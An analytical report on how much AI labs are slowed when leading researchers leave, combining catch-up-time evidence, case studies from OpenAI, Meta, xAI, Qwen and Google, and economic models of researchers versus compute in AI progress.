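The longer lags are probably closer to the truth about general ability, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily do so with private ones. The choice of tests matters for individual models too. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own published results showed the model beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so the apparent near-parity may be overstated.

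All these figures also compare release dates. If a leading lab keeps a finished model private for three months while a follower releases its own immediately, the follower is three months further behind than it seems.

### What catch-up times can and cannot show

Catching up takes more than rediscovering what the leaders know. A new lab must also raise money, obtain chips, hire staff and train the model:

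catch-up time = setting up + learning what the leaders know + training the model

If a lab does these things one after another, rediscovery can't take longer than the total catch-up time. A disrupted lab should need less time than a newcomer because it still has its chips, code, model weights and some of its staff.

The limit is rough. Followers often begin work on a method before the leader releases a model that uses it, as the British and French laser builders apparently did, so a lab four months behind may have spent a year on the problem. More importantly, followers get much of what they know from the leaders, so their speed may show how quickly knowledge spreads rather than how quickly anyone can rediscover it.

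The most direct way to get unwritten research knowledge is to hire people who have it. xAI and Meta both recruited people who had worked at leading labs and brought knowledge the companies would otherwise have had to rediscover. The time xAI and Meta took to catch up is a fair guide to how long a disrupted lab would need if it could hire similar people. A lab would take longer if it couldn't, either because nobody with the right experience wanted to join or because several labs were competing for the same few people.

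Even a published paper that leaves out the crucial details helps followers, because it shows them which direction is promising and saves them from testing many that are not. Most British laser builders first learned that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist*. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, so the leaders can learn from the followers.

Distillation makes catch-up times especially hard to interpret. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities, so the developer can match a test score without learning how the original lab achieved it.

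Epoch AI's compute estimates fit this explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about a ninetieth of the estimated training compute. Distillation and better methods that spread through the field could each account for some of the difference, but the scores don't show how much. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is also very uncertain.

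A disrupted lab keeps its weights, so it can distil from its own best model to make smaller or cheaper models that are about as capable. This would keep its products competitive for a while, but it would help less with the next advance, because a model's answers contain little about how to build a better one. Catch-up times have a similar weakness as evidence, because they measure how long it takes to reach a level that someone else has already reached, while a leading lab that loses its researchers has to go beyond that level without them.

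Followers' record suggests that this last step is hard. In July 2026, the investor Tunguz observed that open models had never taken a clear lead, even though they had competed closely with closed ones for nearly a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap on Epoch AI's index had widened slightly since October 2025. A shortage of chips could explain this as well as a shortage of know-how. But if leading labs relied on a large body of knowledge that others could neither learn nor rediscover, their lead should have grown much larger than a few months.

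### How much is irrecoverable

Almost none of a lab's knowledge is irrecoverable in the strict sense that nobody could ever rediscover it or find something that works as well. Even Fogbank was successfully made again after about a year of trouble, and an AI lab would often replace a lost method before it could reconstruct it. A reasonable estimate is that less than 5% of what a departing research team knows is lost for good in this sense.

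More of this knowledge is irrecoverable in the practical sense that no record, remaining colleague or new recruit can supply it, so the lab has to relearn it through experiments and practice. A rough estimate can start from Meta's nine months. If training took three of them, as in Epoch AI's illustration, six were left for hiring, setting up and learning. Learning alone might have taken three to six months, since a company can hire and learn at the same time. That is 12–25% of the roughly 24 months xAI needed to do everything from the beginning.

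Both inputs are crude. Meta's older code was not at the frontier, so a disrupted leader with better records should have less to relearn. On the other hand, Meta could recruit from every leading lab, and xAI spent some of its 24 months obtaining chips. Allowing for errors in both directions, a lab that lost its whole core research team would probably have to relearn 10–30% of what the team knew, measured by the time it takes to acquire that knowledge. This range is a judgement, and giving more weight to the nuclear laboratories could reasonably lead to a higher one.

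The share should be well below 10% when one person resigns, because close colleagues usually know most of the same things. The top of the range is more likely if a whole team quits halfway through a new line of research, when its best results are still in unfinished experiments and nobody has written down the reasons for running them.

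## What happened when AI labs lost leading researchers

If a lab has to relearn 10–30% of what a departing core team knew, a large loss should set it back by months. Several AI labs fell behind around the time they lost senior people, but some had started falling behind earlier, and rivals kept advancing the frontier. A delay to the frontier is most plausible in the oldest case, when OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic, because OpenAI had a long lead at the time.

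### Seven cases compared

The table ranks labs by their best model on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Version 5, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), 60% of the index relies on private data or hidden answers.

The firm sometimes changes the tests, so scores from different versions are not comparable. A lab's rank is a better guide, though a rough one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place in April 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and took the top three places in late October.

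| Case | Who left | Where they went | The old lab's compute | Its next major model | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | About a dozen people, including 8 of the 31 authors of the GPT-3 paper | Founded Anthropic | Growing, with Microsoft's money | GPT-4, March 2023 | The index did not exist |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Over 90% of staff threatened to leave, but nearly all stayed | Microsoft, if they had left | Unchanged | GPT-4o, May 2024 | The index did not exist before the crisis |
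| Meta, 2023–25 | 11 of the 14 authors of the first Llama paper | Five to Mistral, others elsewhere | Growing fast | Llama 3 in 2024, Llama 4 in 2025, Muse Spark in 2026 | Fourth or lower in mid-2025 and in October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines, January 2026 | Two co-founders, another founding-team member and at least two more researchers | At least four to OpenAI | Small | None released before they left | No model to rank before they left |
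| xAI, 2024–26 | 6 of 12 co-founders | Various places | Very large | Several versions of Grok, up to 4.7 by October 2026 | First in July 2025, fourth or lower in April and October 2026 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team, March 2026 | The technical lead and other senior members | Various places | Limited by US export controls | Qwen3.6, April 2026 | Fourth or lower before and after |
| Google, June–August 2026 | All three technical leads of Gemini, among others | OpenAI, Anthropic and a start-up | Growing fast | Gemini 4, September 2026 | Joint first in April, first in October |

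### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most capable language model, in mid-2020. Its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left around the end of that year, and he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. About a dozen people moved at first, perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's staff, but they had done a larger share of its work on language models. By the end of 2021, eight of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper worked at Anthropic.

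The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic moved almost intact, but it had to leave OpenAI's code, model weights and chips behind. It also had much less money. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, while Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round.

OpenAI stayed ahead of Anthropic, which its former employees founded, for about three years. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, on the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude model, which was weaker. Anthropic had held back an earlier version over safety concerns, so its lag looks longer than it was. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmark results Anthropic published in March 2024. By then, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic.

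The lab with more chips therefore kept the lead at first, as the compute view implies. But money doesn't explain everything that happened later. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later most of its staff had gone to Microsoft. Anthropic, by contrast, became one of the three leading labs, so the people who left OpenAI to found it probably had skills that money alone could not easily buy.

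The split may have slowed OpenAI itself. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, whereas GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by about 15 months. However, OpenAI and Microsoft had to build a new supercomputer for GPT-4, and OpenAI spent more than six months testing the finished model. If Barnett and colleagues are right that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, the delay from all causes was about two years. The split would account for only part of that delay, and possibly none.

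Any delay at OpenAI probably also delayed the frontier, because no rival matched GPT-4 for about a year. In the longer term, the split may have sped up progress, because it created a second strong lab that has competed with OpenAI ever since.

### The threatened move to Microsoft

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's president and three senior researchers resigned the same day. Microsoft offered to employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and almost everyone stayed.

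OpenAI lost only a few days of work in the crisis, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a team leaves. It does show how quickly a team can agree to move together when one employer offers to take everyone, though the signatories may have mainly wanted to pressure the board.

Moving the team to Microsoft would have been unusually easy. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that it had the rights and data it needed to continue the work, so the team might have been able to keep using much of its code. The move could have delayed OpenAI for a very long time but frontier progress by only weeks or months.

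Several leaders left OpenAI permanently in 2024. Ilya Sutskever left in May, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two research leaders all announced their departures on the same day in September. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It released the more capable o3 the following April. The lab had developed the main method before these people left, so o3's success does not show that OpenAI could have found the method without them.

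### Meta's losses and its new team

Fourteen researchers wrote the February 2023 paper on Meta's first Llama model. By Business Insider's count, 11 had left Meta by May 2025, five of them for Mistral, a French company that two of the 14 had co-founded. Meta lost a much larger share of a model's authors than OpenAI did in 2021.

Meta's models kept improving for more than a year after the first authors left. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, which came close to the best closed models of the time. Its paper lists more than 500 contributors, so Meta had replaced a small research team with a large organisation. The next generation, Llama 4, disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version.

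If the departures caused Llama 4's problems, the effect took two years to appear. This is possible, since the researchers who left might have chosen a better design. But by then Meta had reorganised its AI work and many people had made decisions that those researchers had no part in, which makes it harder to link the problems to any one cause.

Meta's 2025 hiring drive is an example of the reverse case, in which a lab gains researchers, and it led to Muse Spark in about nine months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a later model, Muse Wonder, scored 1,659 on a test of knowledge work, against 1,609 for Google's best model. On the usual version of this scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. Meta was still outside the top three labs on the overall index.

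Hiring helped Meta recover, but its spending on chips was also rising. The hiring drive is also a rough test of how much losing people set the other labs back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lost people to Meta in 2025, and nine months later the three were tied for first on Artificial Analysis's index. Any delays were therefore either short or similar at all three labs. Similar delays would leave their ranking unchanged but still delay frontier progress.

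Recruits can also leave. Axios reported that several of Meta's prized hires soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta had to keep recruiting to maintain the team it had assembled at great expense.

### Thinking Machines, xAI and Qwen

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two more researchers left within days. Another co-founder had already gone to Meta.

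The startup had raised about $2 billion, but it had less compute than the established labs and couldn't match their cash offers. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people left mainly for money. The researcher also described earlier frustration over what products the company would make, but said the company had since resolved it.

Young labs like Thinking Machines depend heavily on their early staff. A large lab can reassign people from other projects, and it already has products that earn money. Thinking Machines had released only a tool for adapting other developers' models, so it was less able to absorb the loss. Losing founders could also make it harder to raise money for chips, which would add a second delay to the one caused by lost skill. The former OpenAI researcher speculated that OpenAI had seen a chance to disrupt the startup's fundraising.

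The departures probably slowed frontier progress very little, because Thinking Machines had no frontier model and most of those who left went to a lab that did. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz also stayed together, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph. The bankruptcy studies suggest this should preserve most of what they gain from working together. But Zoph was to report to OpenAI's head of products rather than its head of research, so the move may have sped up product development more than frontier research.

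Half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left by February 2026. EMARKETER's *xAI brain drain escalates pressure in the AI arms race* reported that the two most recent to leave were senior research leaders, one of whom led work on reasoning. It predicted slower decisions, further departures and changes of direction that would delay long-term plans.

Grok 4 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, but by April 2026 xAI was outside the top three. Rivals had overtaken Grok 4 well before February 2026, starting with GPT-5 a month after Grok 4's release, although some of the co-founders had left by then. In October 2026 Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on the test of knowledge work, also ahead of Google's best model. So xAI could still produce a competitive model eight months after losing half its founders. But it has some of the world's largest data centres, and nobody knows how good Grok would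 have been if those founders had stayed.

Alibaba's Qwen team lost its technical lead, Lin Junyang, and other senior members in March 2026, weeks after releasing Qwen3.5. The team released Qwen3.6 models the next month, but one month is too short to plan and train a new generation, so those models mostly reflect work done before the departures. Even a long delay at Alibaba would have had little effect on the frontier, because Alibaba was some way behind it and several other Chinese companies also released strong open-weight models.

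### Google loses the leaders of Gemini

Google's case is the most informative because senior researchers left close together and the company said publicly what it was training. The table shows staff changes alongside the progress of Google's models.

| Date in 2026 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Gemini 3.1 Pro is joint first on the index |
| June | Noam Shazeer leaves for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic | Google misses its planned date for Gemini 3.5 Pro |
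| 22 July | | Gemini 3.5 Pro is in testing, and Gemini 4 is in pre-training |
| 5 August | Demis Hassabis gives up day-to-day management; Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat leave | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes charge of Gemini 4 |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October | | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place on the index |

Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had jointly led the technical work on Gemini, Google's main model, according to a Reuters report summarised in 钛媒体's *谷歌AI大换血，背后究竟发生了什么？*. All three left within about seven weeks, so Gemini lost all its technical leads.

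The researchers who left Google went to different kinds of employer. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, reported that Shazeer would research ways of building models at OpenAI, so a frontier rival gained his skills at once. Dean and Vinyals founded a startup, Discovery Loop, with Le and Ghemawat to build AI systems that run large-scale experiments. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, noted that it had no staff or office. The August departures may therefore have taken more skill away from frontier models than the June ones did, at least for a while. Google kept a financial link as one of the startup's investors, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

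DeepMind's leadership changed less than it appeared to. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, who took over, had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. Promoting the person already doing the job avoids much of the disruption that someone new to it would cause.

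Google also moved people between projects. TMTPost (钛媒体), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that the company had disbanded the science team behind AlphaFold. Over the previous year, most of the AlphaFold paper's authors had moved to other work, some of them to Gemini, and about a quarter of the original full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Such moves help a lab's main model at the expense of other projects, just as newcomers to a dead scientist's subfield help it at the expense of other work.

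### What Google already had in training

The problems with Gemini 3.5 Pro began before the leaders left in June, so those departures could not have caused the problems. Within a week of Shazeer's announcement, Kahn (2026) said in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that Google had already lost the top places on leaderboards and released models more slowly than its rivals. Researchers had been leaving for months by then, including David Silver, an early DeepMind employee who founded his own company. Those earlier departures might have contributed to the problems.

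Staff and management gave other explanations. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given coding enough priority. The Decoder reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next generation of frontier models needed "much larger base models". Labs choose a base model's size before they start pre-training, so this limitation must also date from before June.

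The dates support both explanations, though neither comes from a neutral source. Engineers may blame managers, and a chief executive is more likely to blame a model's size than the loss of famous colleagues.

Gemini 4 is harder to date relative to the departures. On 22 July, in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", but Google did not give the start date. The run began at least two weeks before Dean and Vinyals left, and may have begun before Shazeer left. A run this large needs many smaller tests first, which probably took months, so all three were probably at Google when it made the main decisions about the model's design.

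So Gemini 4 shows that Google could finish a model without its technical leaders, but not that it could design the next one. Still, the remaining staff completed most of the post-training and probably a good part of the pre-training after the leaders left, and they did it quickly. In July the news site 9To5Google guessed that Gemini 4 would arrive in November or December, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026). Google announced the first version on 30 September, ten weeks after Pichai's statement.

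### How good Gemini 4 was

The first version, Argon, scored 53 on the index at launch, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 30 on the same version of the index. Google had gained 23 points in seven months and was back among the top three labs, though it had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro.

*Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Argon did well on benchmarks but disappointed some Google employees in practice, especially at designing the parts of websites that users see. Two insiders saw signs that Google had tuned the model for test scores. Google denied that it underperformed at coding.

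Version 5 of the index, which has a larger share of private tests, gives the sceptics some support. Argon scored 50 on it and GPT-6 Astra 57, although the two models had been level in September. But version 5 also introduced new tests, so tuning may not be the reason for the gap. A lab that seems to have fully recovered on one set of tests can still be behind on another.

Carbon, the second version, was clearly better, scoring 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It came first on four of the nine tests in the index, but trailed Opus 5.5 by 59 to 62 on a separate index of coding agents. Google gave early access only to selected users. 虎嗅网 reported that developers found Carbon two to four times slower than Argon, and that Google was working on a smaller version for its billion users. Google's best model was back at the frontier, but the products that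 most people use were not there yet.

### Lab delay and frontier delay at Google

Google had planned to release a new top model in June but released it at the end of September, three to four months late. Most of the causes seem to predate the departures. The June and August exits probably delayed Gemini 4 by no more than a few weeks, and may not have delayed it at all. This estimate assumes that the model's design was already settled. If the former leaders had a plan for post-training that nobody else could carry out, their exits caused a longer delay, but that seems unlikely because the model launched only ten weeks after Pichai's statement.

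Google's delay probably held back the frontier by almost no time. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models while Google was behind, and Claude Opus 5.5 was within a point of Carbon's score before Carbon came out. Google's score had risen by a little over three points a month since February. At that pace, gaining one point takes less than two weeks, although the two versions of the index have different scales.

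Investors expected more damage. Kahn reported that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the first trading day after the news about Shazeer and Jumper. That is about $200 billion for a company worth around $4 trillion. But markets fell around the world that week, and share prices reflect profits many years ahead rather than the date of the next model.

### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

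**Struggling labs lose more people**, so a lab that falls behind after a departure might have fallen behind anyway. Researchers want to work where they have enough compute and their ideas will reach users, and a lab with delayed models may offer neither. At Google, some of the departures came after the delays.

A lab's success can also cause departures, because its people receive the best offers and some can afford to leave once their shares have become valuable. OpenAI was far ahead when Anthropic's founders left, so its continued success partly reflects how strong it already was.

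**The effects may not appear until the next generation of models.** A lab that loses its research leaders can still finish the models they designed, so its results may look unaffected for six months or so. Google's success in October and Qwen's next release are therefore weak evidence about the effect of losing them. Gains from hiring are delayed too, since people who joined OpenAI and Anthropic in June can have had little influence on the models those labs released in September. A fairer test will be the first Gemini model whose main design choices Google made after August 2026, which is unlikely to appear before 2027.

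**Compute also changed when researchers left** in most of the cases. The Week's *Google* (2026) reports that Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. 凤凰网's *净利润暴增3倍，谷歌让马斯克带着上天了* (2026) reports that Pichai said Gemini training got priority for the company's own AI chips over search, YouTube and cloud customers. A lab that loses researchers but gains chips may release a better model even if the departures harmed its work.

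Suppose the departures alone would have delayed Gemini 4 by two months and the extra chips alone would have brought it forward by two months. The model would arrive on schedule, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the departures had no effect. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI after 2021, Meta after 2025 and xAI, which were all adding large amounts of compute.

**Rivals are a poor comparison group.** Difference-in-differences requires a similar lab that the departure did not affect, but a researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI affects both. If the move slows Google by one month and speeds up OpenAI by one month, the gap between them grows by two months, so comparing them would overstate Google's delay by a factor of two. Because there are only three labs at the frontier and people move among all of them, none can serve as an unaffected comparison.

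The choice of cases adds another bias. Journalists write about departures when the people are famous or the lab is in trouble, but much less when a lab quietly loses a strong team and carries on. Failed companies are also easy to overlook because they have no later models to rank.

Rankings can also hide a delay. A lab with a lead of more than two months can lose two months and stay in first place, but if the leaders are close together, losing two weeks can drop it to third. In October 2026, two points separated the first lab from the third, so a change of rank between them was very weak evidence of how many months a lab had gained or lost.

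These problems make it hard to estimate how long a lab was delayed, but they matter less for judging whether the delay was very large. OpenAI did not struggle to build GPT-4 after 2021, and xAI kept producing competitive models after losing half its founders. Both outcomes would be surprising if a few people in each lab had been indispensable. The cases are compatible with lab delays of zero to several months, or somewhat longer for OpenAI after 2021.

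The range for the frontier since 2024 is narrower, because at least two other labs have usually been close behind the leader. In almost every case here, the people who left were soon building AI somewhere else, so the record provides little evidence about what would happen if several leading labs lost their research leaders at once and those people stopped working on AI.

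## How much progress depends on researchers rather than compute

Most labs that lost leading researchers were adding chips at the same time, so their records don't show the effect of people separately from that of compute. Economists handle this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that relates what an organisation produces to what it uses. They can use it to ask how much research a lab would do with half its staff and the same chips. The answer depends on how well the lab could use compute in place of people and which of the two was already scarce.

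### A formula for research output

A common formula for AI research has two inputs:

Y = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the lab's research output in a given period, L is its research labour and K is its experiment compute. θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight compute has. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, but economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. Above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. (At exactly 1 the formula reduces to K^θ × L^(1−θ).)

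Suppose θ = 0.5 and a lab starts with K = 1 and L = 1, so its output is 1. The table shows its output at different levels of research labour, with compute held fixed.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Twice as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| A tenth | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

When researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other, adding researchers helps little, but losing them hurts more. At an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of new researchers could not double the lab's output, because they would run out of chips, while losing nine-tenths of its current researchers would cut output by more than four-fifths. Compute can therefore limit what additional researchers could do without making the current ones dispensable.

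The argument does hold if compute is already the scarcer input. If the same lab had four times as many researchers and no more chips, halving its staff would reduce its output by 17% at σ = 0.5, 29% at σ = 1 and 35% at σ = 2. Poor substitution then makes the loss smaller instead of larger, because many of the people who left would have been waiting for chips.

The formula treats all researchers as identical and ignores team-specific capital, so it is more useful for working out what a belief about compute implies than for predicting the effect of a particular resignation.

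### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour. They wanted to know how much automation would speed up AI research, but half of their comparison is about having less labour. The chip in the table is Nvidia's H100.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
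|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier company today | Like a frontier company today after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, and that AutomatedCorp would achieve about 20 times as much as NormalCorp. The argument is that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should also expect AutomatedCorp to be far ahead, unless the amount of labour that labs happen to have now is special in some way.

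These guesses imply an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output for a 1% change in an input. SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp (a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff) and makes about ten times less progress, which implies a constant elasticity of 0.42 (250^0.42 is about 10). The step up to AutomatedCorp implies an elasticity of 0.38. At an elasticity of 0.4, a lab that lost half its labour would slow down by about a quarter. This estimate probably overstates the effect of headcount alone, because SlowCorp also has no one better than the median.

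Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetrical. The best researchers may matter much more than typical ones, in which case SlowCorp loses its most important people while AutomatedCorp gains many it hardly needs. A company may also have balanced its spending on staff and chips, so a big change in either direction would leave it with the wrong mix. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the usual water would gain little. They doubt that this balance matters much for AI, since research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without making either input useless.

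Critics replied that labs have adapted to their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and no established way of using that many, and an ordinary pre-training run would not finish in the week it has. An industry that had always had few researchers and plenty of chips would train models in a day by using far more chips at once, and it would have automated the routine testing of settings long ago. That version of SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, though nobody can say by how much.

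This objection weakens the case for a twentyfold speed-up, but it helps explain what happens to a disrupted lab. If half of a lab's researchers leave next month, its plans, code and division of work will suit a staff twice as large. At first, the remaining researchers will use the spare chips poorly. Within a year they may have automated routine experiments and dropped the projects that needed the most attention. In the formula, σ starts low and rises, so the loss is greatest in the first few months.

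### What researchers at the labs expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In a similar question, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, with each copy working 30 times as fast. Labour would grow 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its usual rate.

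| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years, and 30 years of progress in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | About 3 times |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years of progress in under 4 months, and 10 years of progress in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years of progress in 1 year, and 10 years of progress in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

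Most of them said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. For a lab with such a backlog, the main effect of losing a few people could be a shorter queue.

Whether researchers or compute limit progress more depends on the kind of work. Writing the code takes most of the time in small experiments, and one researcher said that fine-tuning (adapting a trained model with a modest amount of extra training) depends more on talent than on compute. Losing researchers would probably slow this work first. Large experiments depend more on chips, and small experiments can't always replace large ones. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

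The interviews covered only a gain in labour, so the low estimates don't show that losing people would matter little. Suppose that 900 times as much labour would only double the pace. That fits a constant elasticity of 0.1, at which losing half the staff reduces output by 7%. It fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 with equal weights on labour and compute just as well, and then losing half the staff reduces output by 33%. Forethought also notes that it found all five interviewees through its own professional contacts, and that their views probably best represent people who expect fast progress.

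### Estimates from what labs bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ instead of guessing it. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more strongly a lab responds to such a change by using more compute per employee, the better the two inputs substitute for each other:

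ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute a good substitute for people.

Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. A lab with ten times as many chips can run no more of these experiments if training a frontier model also takes ten times as much compute. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

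The choice between the two versions also matters for Greenblatt and Lifland's argument. In the replies to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one critic wrote that the real bottleneck is near-frontier experiments, and that their number did not grow ten-million-fold after AlexNet. Someone suggested in response that a company short of chips could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size. The company would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress, but might make that up quickly if it could improve small models much faster.

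The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second version therefore assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, although the two sources may define training differently. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute mild complements rather than good substitutes.

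Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct, and they plan randomised trials. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still described the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

The disagreement over σ matters less for departures than for automation. In a lab with a balanced mix of researchers and compute and equal weights on the two, losing half the staff cuts output by 27% at σ = 2.58 and by 50% at σ = 0. Automation would bring an enormous speed-up at σ = 2.58 and none at σ = 0. But if σ is close to zero and chips are already the limit, losing some of the staff does not reduce output. The effect of departures may therefore depend more on which input is scarce now than on the exact value of σ. Labs compete fiercely for both researchers and chips, which suggests that they have no surplus of either.

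### What a cut in compute would do

According to a model posted on LessWrong in 2026, a company that lost 90% of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8). This assumes the company cuts compute by the same proportion for experiments, the AI agents that help with research, and the final training of its models.

In the model, a company's capability grows as it does more training, and each hour of training adds more capability as its software improves, meaning that the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model. When the company's training is cut to a tenth, its capability immediately starts growing at a tenth of the former rate. The company still has its best model and everything it knows about training, so the growth rate then partly recovers as its software improves.

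Two things prevent a full recovery. With fewer experiments, the company finds improvements more slowly. It also needs more of them to reach the same capability, because better software has to make up for the missing chips, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After the adjustment, the lasting slowdown is:

slowdown = (n × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here n is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If they don't become harder (β = 0), the slowdown is n. As β rises, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. For example, with n = 3.2 and β = 1, the slowdown is 5.7.

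A tenfold cut in research compute might well make progress about 3.2 times slower. This follows from the assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, an elasticity of one half. The LessWrong model gives a larger slowdown, mainly because the company it describes also loses training compute.

Losing labour matters little in the LessWrong model. The cut leaves the company with a tenth as many AI agents, but its research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute, and the loss of labour matters less as automation advances. The lab with four times as many researchers was in a similar position, since chips were already its scarcer input. If the cut comes about two years before AI can fully automate coding, when people still do more of the work, the slowdown is closer to five than six.

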